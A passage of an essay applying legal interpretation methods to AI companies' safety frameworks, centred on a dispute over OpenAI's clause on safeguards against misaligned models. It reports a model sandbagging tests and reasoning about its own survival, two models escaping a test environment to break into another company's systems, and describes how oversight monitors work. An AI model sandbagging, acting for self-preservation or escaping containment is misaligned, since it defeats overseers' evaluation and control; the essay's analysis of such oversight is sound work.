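# Textualist and purposive interpretation of corporate AI safety commitments

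## What a safety framework promises and how lawyers read unclear rules

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which model abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that proposed the idea in 2023.

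Most of the promises are conditional. If a model turns out to be able to do a certain thing, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. Some clauses can be read in more than one way, and the choice of reading can decide whether a company may release a model. Courts face the same problem with statutes and contracts, and lawyers disagree about which method of interpretation is right. Some follow the words of a rule, some its purpose, and some what its drafters intended. Safety frameworks have no court of their own, so the staff who apply a clause and the outsiders who check on them are the first to choose a method, and both groups often do so without naming it.

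### The parts of a clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, is a convenient example. It covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of ability that trigger requirements. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a route with no ready precedent. Harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

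Simplified, the High clause for biology and chemistry states that if a model can give a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. Four parts of that sentence can be disputed.

The threshold is the "if" in the commitment, and OpenAI defined part of it. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI counts only help beyond what the same person would have got from 2021 tools. It did not say how much more help is "meaningful". OpenAI runs automated tests with target scores set in advance, but a high score only indicates that a model may have reached the threshold. The finding itself rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

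A safeguard is a measure that the clause requires once a model reaches the threshold. The clause requires protection against misuse before OpenAI releases the model outside the company, and security controls around the model while OpenAI is still developing it. An appendix gives examples of protection against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users' requests and limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI warns there against reading the examples as a full list of what it will do at a given launch.

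OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks its existing safety paperwork does not address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as any system used only inside the company that acts on its own over many steps and substantially advances the frontier. A smaller model that OpenAI derives from one already below the High threshold ordinarily needs nothing new. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model.

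OpenAI promises that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's abilities, how harm could occur, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It then makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate may accept or reject. The board can reverse that decision.

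OpenAI's launch post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old, but objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Both can be right. OpenAI did add a procedure that requires staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure it and a level it has to reach. But staff choose that level separately for each launch, so the people who apply the clause also set its most important number.

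### Ambiguity, vagueness, gaps and conflicts

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of unclear wording because they are resolved differently. Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. For instance, OpenAI tracks a danger only if nobody can "currently" cause it with "existing tools and resources", and then adds "available as of 2021" as an example. A reader may therefore compare the danger with today's tools or those of 2021. Wording is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Under one test for Critical self-improvement, a model must make AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 "for several months", and it is unclear whether ten weeks is enough.

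Evidence about what the drafter had in mind may resolve an ambiguity, since the drafter probably meant one thing or the other. It seldom resolves vagueness, because a person who writes "several" usually has no number in mind, and somebody still has to decide which numbers count.

A gap is a case for which the document has no rule. For example, under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework has no rule for what happens if that developer then withdraws its model.

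Clauses conflict when they answer the same question differently. OpenAI's general rule requires every model at High capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment, but the entry for self-improvement at High requires only security controls. One lawyer would apply the maxim that a specific provision prevails over a general one. Another would reply that the entry adds to the general rule rather than replacing it.

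### Words, purpose and intention

The standard example for the rival methods is a sign banning vehicles from a park. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958 to argue that a word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled cases, like the car, and a fringe of doubtful ones, like roller skates, where a judge has to look beyond the word. The American Lon Fuller replied that year with the example of a working army truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck clearly belongs to the core, but it is far from obvious that the sign forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that even the easy cases are easy only because readers know the rule's purpose.

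The example does more work with a little history. Suppose that a town council put up the sign after a car had hit a child, and that it announced the aim of keeping people on foot safe from moving traffic. Suppose also that the members had agreed among themselves, in letters that survive, that they meant motor vehicles and that bicycles could stay. Textualism reads a rule by what its words would convey to a reasonable reader at the time of issue. Purposivism reads it so that it serves its aim. Intentionalism reads it by what the drafters actually meant. Each pair of methods parts company somewhere:

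| Case | Textualism | Purposivism | Intentionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck on a pedestal | Keep out: a truck is a vehicle | May enter: it cannot hit anyone | Unsettled: the members meant motor vehicles but never thought of monuments |
| Cyclist speeding through a crowd | Probably keep out: most people would call a bicycle a vehicle | Keep out: people on foot are in danger | May enter: the members agreed on bicycles |
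| Galloping horse | May enter: a horse is not a vehicle | Keep out: the danger is the same | May enter: the members meant motor vehicles |

The table makes the methods look more mechanical than they are. A careful textualist considers how a reasonable visitor would read the sign, and may well conclude that it doesn't cover monuments, so the truck can come in after all. Purposivists have to decide how broadly to state the council's aim. A quiet electric cart at walking pace is compatible with keeping the park safe, but not with keeping it free of machines. Intentionalists have to find one intention among a council's several members. They face the same problem with a company, because the researcher who drafted a clause, the lawyer who trimmed it and the executive who approved it may each have meant something different.

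*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys how AI systems might themselves follow legal rules and methods. It puts textualism in one group of interpretive methods and purposivism and intentionalism together in another. For safety frameworks, it is better to keep purpose and intention apart because the evidence for them is in different places. A company usually publishes its aims in the framework's opening pages, while evidence of what a drafter meant has to come from drafts, messages and memory, most of it inside the company.

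### Neither a statute nor a contract

Methods for interpreting statutes and contracts rely on features that a safety framework lacks. Legislators debate a statute, vote on it and leave a public record, and a court with no stake in the outcome later rules on what it means. Kolt and colleagues point out that such publicly accountable institutions differ markedly from the private corporations that now shape AI. No legislature voted on OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee that settles doubts about what the framework covers.

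Each party to a contract gives something up in exchange for the other's promises, and each can refuse the terms. Contract lawyers can therefore ask what both sides understood, and can interpret an unclear phrase against the side that wrote it. The public gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for the framework and had no chance to remove the word "sufficiently". An ordinary reader usually can't enforce the framework either, although laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 have begun to require large developers to comply with what they publish.

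A corporate AI safety framework is a one-sided public promise that its maker can amend. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and promises to review it at least once a year. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

Such changes can alter a framework's central promise. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) allowed itself to deploy only models whose risk, after protective measures, scored "medium" or lower, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced that scoring with the standard "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI explained that repeating the ability tests on a protected model had been a "flawed" way to judge the protection. Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee...*,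 compared what the new text permits with what it claims, and concluded that managing AI risks requires firmer governance than industry self-regulation.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework, saying the existing one no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had just found that its coming model Astra might be at Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the finding under the existing framework, which it was preparing to replace. This was the first time OpenAI had placed any model at that level.

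Some lawyers defend textualism by saying that a legislature can pass a new statute if it dislikes the result. A company can change its safety framework far more easily, so by this argument the case for holding it to the text until then is stronger. But drafters who expect to revise a document every year may write it loosely, as a statement of their current thinking, and a close reader may find distinctions the drafters never intended.

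### Where the drafters went

Staff who must apply a clause they didn't write can most easily learn what it meant by asking the people who did. At OpenAI, the people to ask have moved repeatedly. The 2023 version of the framework made a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry responsible for maintaining it. OpenAI reassigned Madry to work on AI reasoning in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng followed. By late December 2025, the post had no permanent holder (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*).

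Version 2 names no authors, and it is uncertain who led the drafting. The best evidence is a spokesperson's remark in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that Candela "was really closely involved" in preparing it, which makes him an important contributor but not necessarily the lead. Candela had by then given up the preparedness post and become an intern on a health-care team, and OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025) shows that he was head of recruiting by July 2025. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework, but that does not prove she wrote it.

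These accounts all predate February 2026, when a public dispute began over version 2's clause on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend). They show that a close contributor had left preparedness work within months of publication, but not where Candela or Agarwal was when the dispute began. A move inside the company also differs from a departure because colleagues can still question the head of recruiting, which an outside critic mostly cannot do.

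Some of the turnover is deliberate. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, though the leadership may reappoint people for continuity.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run preparedness, a role Scandinaro held for about five months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders for each field report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both accounts have separate leaders for separate subjects, and the dispute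 is over whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost its previous head of safety, its head of ethics and its chief futurist around the same time.

A reorganisation can displace a clause's drafter and also leave the clause referring to a team that no longer exists. The 2023 version directed the Preparedness team to coordinate with several others, including Superalignment, a group working on the control of future, more capable systems. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024 but did not publish version 2 until April 2025. In the months between, Preparedness could not follow that part of the instruction as written.

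David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve launches, has also resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (4 October 2026). Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Neither account credits Robinson with helping to write the framework. But both versions were published during Robinson's three and a half years at the company, and a person who writes launch reports learns how colleagues have interpreted the clauses from one model to the next. Lawyers also treat such practice as evidence of meaning, though it is harder to recover from the text than a stated aim.

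## Plain meaning: OpenAI's clause on safeguards against misaligned models

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for a new model that writes and runs software. The company therefore had to apply safeguards that it had promised almost ten months earlier in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and that no earlier launch had required. One of them protects against a misaligned model in use inside the company. Within days, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the clause requiring it covered GPT-5.3-Codex. They argued mainly from the wording, so the dispute is a good test of textualism.

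### How a textualist reads a clause

A textualist begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, unless the document defines them. The textualist then reads the clause as part of the whole document, because the wording of one part often clarifies another. Headings and layout are part of that context, though courts usually use a heading to resolve doubt and not to override clear words. Each provision is presumed to have some effect, so a reading that makes another provision pointless is suspect. If two provisions conflict, the specific one usually prevails over the general one. Lawyers call these rules of thumb canons of interpretation.

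*Yates v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015, shows how much context can narrow a phrase's dictionary meaning. An inspector found undersized grouper on John Yates's fishing boat, and Yates had the crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. A fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, but four justices concluded that the phrase covers only objects used to record or preserve information. They relied on the section's heading, which mentions only records, on the words "record" and "document" before the phrase, and on a neighbouring provision that the broad reading would have made redundant. A fifth justice agreed with the result, so Yates won. The four dissenters considered the same context and thought the phrase clearly covered fish.

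The canons do not dictate a single reading. In 1950 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn set them out in opposing pairs to show that a lawyer could find one for nearly any result. They also assume a careful drafter, which is a convenient fiction about legislatures and may be even further from the truth for companies. For an outsider, they are mainly useful for finding the places in a document where an answer might be.

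### The clause and the two readings

OpenAI set out its thresholds in a table with a row for each level in each field. Shortened, the row for High cybersecurity looks like this:

| Threshold | Risk | Risk-specific safeguard guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | More and larger automated attacks could upset the balance between attack and defence. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can bypass OpenAI's own controls could undermine its ability to manage all other risks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to better cyberdefence |

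The disputed item is in the last column. There, OpenAI commits to "require" safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards must meet its High standard, and an appendix gives examples.

Long-range autonomy, which appears only in the middle column, has its own entry in a second table of what OpenAI calls Research Categories, abilities it studies but has not set thresholds for. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy there as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions that is enough to cause a High-level danger such as a cyberattack. The definition includes tricking people when an attack depends on it.

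On the critics' reading, High capability in cybersecurity is enough. Once such a model is in large-scale internal use, OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the model must also have long-range autonomy. These are two distinct meanings, so the dispute is about ambiguity. ("Large-scale" is vague on either reading, but nobody made much of that in February.)

In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the existing wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards apply regardless of a model's autonomy. It said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that future versions of the framework would make this more explicit. OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the column on risks, and the phrase does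 not appear in the column that contains the requirement.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both sides five days after the launch in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework. A spokesperson added that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". As fallback arguments, the Midas Project said that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing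 tasks alone, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before a release, not in the release documents.

OpenAI's note claims that the wording is ambiguous and that the drafters intended one particular meaning. Anyone with the document can check the first claim. The second depends on what the drafters had in mind in the spring of 2025, and the card includes no draft or earlier statement that shows this. Both claims can be true, because a drafter can write an ambiguous sentence and mean only one of its senses. But a textualist would disregard the second claim, and by calling the wording ambiguous, OpenAI conceded that the critics' reading is consistent with the words.

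### What depended on the answer

OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for about five months, and by February the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions afterward and could not stop them. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring therefore did not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. In a Safeguards Report, staff list the ways a severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk.

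Critics read the clause as already requiring a set of safeguards, and OpenAI had just described its main one as inadequate. OpenAI read the clause as requiring nothing yet. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January, gave this disagreement practical consequences.

The admission does not prove a breach, even on the critics' reading. The framework's appendix on misaligned models lists five claims that OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe enough, and one or more of them may suffice:

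- the model cannot act autonomously
- it reliably applies human values
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm
- human and AI overseers would detect and prevent harmful actions
- its surroundings give it no means of doing serious damage

Monitoring bears mostly on oversight. OpenAI could have relied on another safeguard instead, and the card contains some evidence it could have used. OpenAI took its monitoring results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found low rates of deception. But Apollo also found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests of what it knew, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The card does not set out an argument from this evidence that internal use was safe, and on OpenAI's reading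 it did not need to.

### The wording and the layout

The wording of the requirement itself better supports the critics' reading. "Require" is a strong verb, and the item is limited to "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. Elsewhere in the same column, OpenAI states its conditions explicitly. In biology and chemistry, safeguards against misuse are due "before external deployment". At the Critical level, the company must halt development "until" it has specified adequate standards. In the table of research categories, two of the five responses begin with "If". OpenAI could also have written "for models with long-range autonomy", so a reader may reasonably suppose that the omission is meaningful.

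The general passages about the table support the same reading. OpenAI introduces the table as a breakdown of thresholds, risks and "safeguards for those thresholds". Section 4, on how staff choose safeguards, states that each threshold has a corresponding class of guidelines. Both passages tie the safeguards to the threshold, and the threshold for High cybersecurity does not mention long-range autonomy. On this view, the middle column explains why OpenAI set the threshold where it did. Similarly, a road sign that reads "Slow: children crossing" gives the reason for slowing down, but drivers must slow down even if they see no children.

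OpenAI can answer from the column headings. The requirement appears under "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each item should respond to a particular risk. The middle column describes two risks. One is that attackers use the model to launch more attacks, which the safeguards against misuse address. The other is that a model gets past OpenAI's own controls, and this is the only risk in the row that misalignment safeguards could address. Its description begins with the autonomy condition, so if a model has no long-range autonomy, the risk as OpenAI described it doesn't arise and the safeguard has nothing to guard against. The framework's change log supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote there that it was planning safeguards "tailored to the specific risks they are intended to address".

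The table of research categories also gives OpenAI's reading some support. In the row for long-range autonomy, the listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked field. Read literally and in isolation, that sentence would require a report for every High model, even one that can do nothing unsupervised. A sensible reader infers from the row's first entry that the model must also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI is in effect asking readers to infer a missing condition in the cybersecurity row in the same way.

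A critic might reply, with good reason, that the parallel doesn't quite hold. In the research table, the missing condition comes from the column that names a capability. The matching column in the main table contains the threshold, which the critics already read into the requirement. OpenAI's condition comes from a different column, which describes what could go wrong. Treating the two tables alike therefore leads to the critics' reading.

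### Words with nothing to do

The critics can also argue from the canon against idle words. The research table already calls for a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any field. If the cybersecurity item requires the same combination, it seems only to repeat that entry.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI headed that column of the research table "Potential response" and postponed decisions about safeguards for internal deployment until the category "matures". Even on OpenAI's reading, then, the cybersecurity item turns a potential report into a requirement for actual safeguards, sets a standard for them and ties them to large-scale internal use. The framework also has overlaps elsewhere. Another research category, "Undermining Safeguards", covers much of the same danger as the second risk in the cybersecurity row.

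The critics have a better argument from the appendix. The first of its five claims is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is long-range autonomy tests showing that the model cannot act as the danger requires. On OpenAI's reading, misalignment safeguards are needed only if a model has long-range autonomy, in which case the claim is false. If the model lacks that autonomy, OpenAI has no reason to make the claim. Only the High cybersecurity row of the main table refers to this part of the appendix, so on this reading the claim would have almost no use there. On the critics' reading, the requirement applies to every High cyber model in large-scale internal use, and one way to meet it is to show that the model lacks autonomy.

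The claim could still serve some purpose in marginal cases. A model might be autonomous enough for one kind of attack and not for another, or OpenAI's staff might use the entry to record why the condition isn't met. The canon against idle words also has less force here, because OpenAI evidently did not proofread the list closely and left some idle words in by accident. In the published document, the entry on autonomy ends with a stray sentence about the model's values, and the same sentence appears again directly below as a separate entry.

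The preference for specific provisions over general ones adds little here, because it applies to provisions that conflict, and on either reading a company could comply with both tables. The two sides can also dispute which provision is more specific. The critics can say the cybersecurity item is the specific rule, because it covers one field and one kind of deployment, and the research table is the general one. OpenAI can reply that the description of the risk is more specific still.

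### Condition or defence

Section 4 and the appendix also contain the best support for OpenAI outside the table. Under section 4, staff first identify the "plausible ways" a severe harm could happen in the proposed deployment, then pick safeguards for each. If the model cannot act for long without direction, breaking out of OpenAI's controls may not be one of those ways. The appendix similarly begins by stating that capabilities pose this kind of risk when models can "autonomously execute a severe harm".

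Yet these passages describe an analysis that staff carry out once a model has reached a threshold, and they tell staff to consider autonomy during that analysis without making it a condition for starting. Lawyers would recognise this as the difference between an element that one side has to establish before a rule applies and a defence that the other side has to establish afterwards. If autonomy is a condition, misalignment safeguards can wait until somebody finds that a model has it, but if a lack of autonomy is a defence, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it, and the evidence in a Safeguards Report has to satisfy the Safety Advisory Group.

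For GPT-5.3-Codex, that difference was large, because the evidence was thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and had "had to lean on proxy evaluations", such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. The other results in the card are mixed:

- On OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI read the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".
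- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that test planning and recovery from errors. It solved none of them.

A Safety Advisory Group that reviewed this evidence could fairly conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it would have had more difficulty proving it. Apollo Research found a marked rise in the model's ability to sabotage AI research and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". Apollo's tasks were short, so they do not measure long-range autonomy directly, but its warning still applies because the claim that the model can't act alone is an argument from inability.

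OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule the possibility out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company has done this with capability thresholds "out of an abundance of caution". By contrast, OpenAI treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. The Preparedness Framework doesn't forbid this, since it sets no threshold for long-range autonomy. But the two abilities overlap by definition. A model can reach High by automating cyberattacks from end to end, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs. Since OpenAI could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, it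 is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, unless it had in mind attacks that are fully automatic but short.

On the text alone, the critics have the better reading. The requirement has no autonomy condition, the framework ties safeguards to thresholds, and the appendix leaves it to OpenAI to show a lack of autonomy. The clause is still ambiguous, because a reader who starts with the column headings and asks what each safeguard is for will naturally arrive at OpenAI's reading. Even on the critics' reading, the clause is less demanding than it seemed in the February argument, since OpenAI could have met it with a good enough demonstration that the model cannot act alone for long.

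### A reading from before the dispute

Textualists care about how reasonable readers understood the words when the rule was published, and later arguments by interested parties are poor evidence of that. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, provided better evidence for this clause. He worked through version 2 in April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at High for cybersecurity and nothing depended on the clause's meaning.

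In AI Lab Watch's post, Stein-Perlman wrote that "cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This gives the critics less than they need, because it rules out biology and self-improvement as triggers but leaves open whether cybersecurity is enough without autonomy. In the list of requirements further down, Stein-Perlman attached misalignment safeguards to High cyber capability in large-scale internal use, but qualified this with "probably". A footnote to that word says the safeguards may be required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and concludes that "it's not clear". In another footnote, Stein-Perlman reads from the research table through to the appendix, much as a court might, and calls the result "confusing". These doubts already appear in a September 2025 copy of the post, so Stein-Perlman did not add them in response to the dispute.

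Stein-Perlman, a severe critic of OpenAI with no motive to invent excuses for it, leaned towards the stricter reading but noticed the other one. That weakens Calvin's view that the clause is unambiguous, and makes it harder to argue that OpenAI discovered the ambiguity only when it became convenient. But the doubt had been public for almost ten months when OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the problem, which gives some support to the Midas Project's complaint about timing. Other commentary that spring simply listed the safeguards as a requirement for High cyber models, without further comment. These few specialists are a small sample of reasonable readers, but they are the only ones who read the clause without knowing whom it would embarrass.

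### July 2026: both conditions at once

The choice of reading mattered only while OpenAI's High cyber models lacked long-range autonomy, and by July 2026 that claim was difficult to maintain. That month, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, reportedly working without direction for days. OpenAI had avoided the requirement in February by denying that its model had long-range autonomy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who argued that the models in the July incident "clearly" had it, "so where are the safeguards now".

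The argument is clever because it starts from OpenAI's interpretation. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already treating as High for cybersecurity. If it also had long-range autonomy, the misalignment safeguards were required under either interpretation, leaving only the factual question of whether OpenAI had them.

The autonomy condition appears to have been met. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy concerns what a model is able to do, regardless of the damage it actually causes, and the company's own example is a cyberattack without human direction. A defender could still object that the definition refers to a High-level danger, which implies severe harm, and that a theft of test answers falls far short of that. OpenAI had also described such a model in a post of 20 July, which discussed an internal model "designed to work autonomously for very long periods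 of time" that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture in the spring. After staff noticed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, built new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

That sequence looks much like the safeguards the clause is about. It doesn't show that OpenAI was applying the clause, though, and the meaning of "deployment" is still in dispute. OpenAI described the internal use of this model as "limited", which may not amount to large-scale internal deployment. The Hugging Face models escaped during an evaluation, and a test run isn't obviously a deployment. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that the models had the relevant abilities than that OpenAI broke the clause. To show a breach, a critic would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the models and what protections were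 in place. OpenAI told Nolan only that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

OpenAI supplied some of the missing facts in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The new system comes much closer to providing what was lacking according to the February card. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates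 that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. These facts don't establish what was in place for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but they show that OpenAI was building safeguards that can interrupt misaligned models, which its February system could not do.

### The clause since February

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not published new wording for the clause. In the February note, it promised to make future versions of the framework more explicit but did not amend the existing one. A textualist would treat the note as an argument about the April 2025 text, since a later explanation can't change what the words meant when OpenAI published them.

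OpenAI has been slow to publish the promised version. In August it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. In its September finding on Astra, it still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, mentions a framework in progress that would codify newer practices for training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, at which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. The Frontier Governance Framework has a section on loss of control but no counterpart to the disputed clause, and OpenAI states in it that it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework.

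The clause appears in the framework's row for High capability, and the strongest models are now above that level. Astra is at Critical for cybersecurity, where the framework is stricter, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its release describes stronger protection against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". The clause's ambiguity now matters mainly for models that are High but not Critical. Staff deciding whether one of those models needs misalignment safeguards still work from the April 2025 wording.

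## Threshold and scope words: "Critical", "halt", "deployed", "frontier"

If a model reaches Critical, the level above High, OpenAI has promised to stop developing it, at least for a time, as well as add safeguards. Whether that duty applies depends on words of degree such as "many" and "hardened", and close reading settles less here than it did in the dispute over misaligned models.

In that dispute, a reader could test two readings against the headings, the appendix and the neighbouring table. A vague word like "many" doesn't give the reader two distinct readings to compare. Ten, thirty and a hundred systems all count as "many", and although the canons may exclude the extremes, the rest of the document seldom indicates a threshold between them.

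Montana had a similarly vague rule in the late 1990s, when it set no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only that drivers go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's supreme court struck the rule down in 1998 because drivers could not know in advance what it forbade and each officer could decide for himself. No court can strike down a safety framework for vagueness in this way. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes the finding, so the vaguer the threshold, the more the decision depends on the committee's judgment rather than the document's text.

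### Two ways to reach Critical

"Critical" is a defined term, so it doesn't matter whether an incident was critical in the everyday sense. OpenAI's definition for cybersecurity contains two tests joined by a capitalized "OR", so a model that meets either one is Critical.

Under what may be called the exploit test, a model with tools must be able, "without human intervention", to find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must also be able to do this against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Under the strategy test, a model must be able to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

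The phrase "of all severity levels" is ambiguous as well as vague. It may describe a range, so that the model must be able to produce exploits at every level up to the gravest. It may also mean "whatever their severity", as when a club welcomes players of all abilities, in which case even minor exploits count. The range reading is more natural after "can" and fits the nearby description of the risk, where OpenAI worried about exploits "for all software" and attacks on military and industrial systems. But the framework doesn't include a severity scale, so a reader still has to decide how grave the worst exploits must be.

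The threshold's terms "many", "hardened" and "critical" are all matters of degree. A hardened system has added protections against attack, as nearly all serious software does to some extent. "Critical systems" could mean power grids and hospitals, or any software on which a lot depends, such as a popular browser; the term is unrelated to the Critical level. Reading every word strictly gives a threshold that few models would ever reach. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought it sounded "extremely high".

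The strategy test omits "many" and "all severity levels", but its word "novel" is also difficult to interpret. OpenAI's column on risks helps by giving examples of novel operations, including an attack that involves "novel zero-days". A zero-day is new by definition, so any attack that uses one would seem to qualify. On that reading, the strategy test is much easier to pass than the exploit test.

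Both tests predate version 2. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2023 version, quotes the strategy test in the same words. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), found the cyber thresholds reworded but "essentially unchanged". The drafters therefore chose these words when no model was close to meeting the tests and they had no real cases to apply them to.

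### What "halt further development" requires

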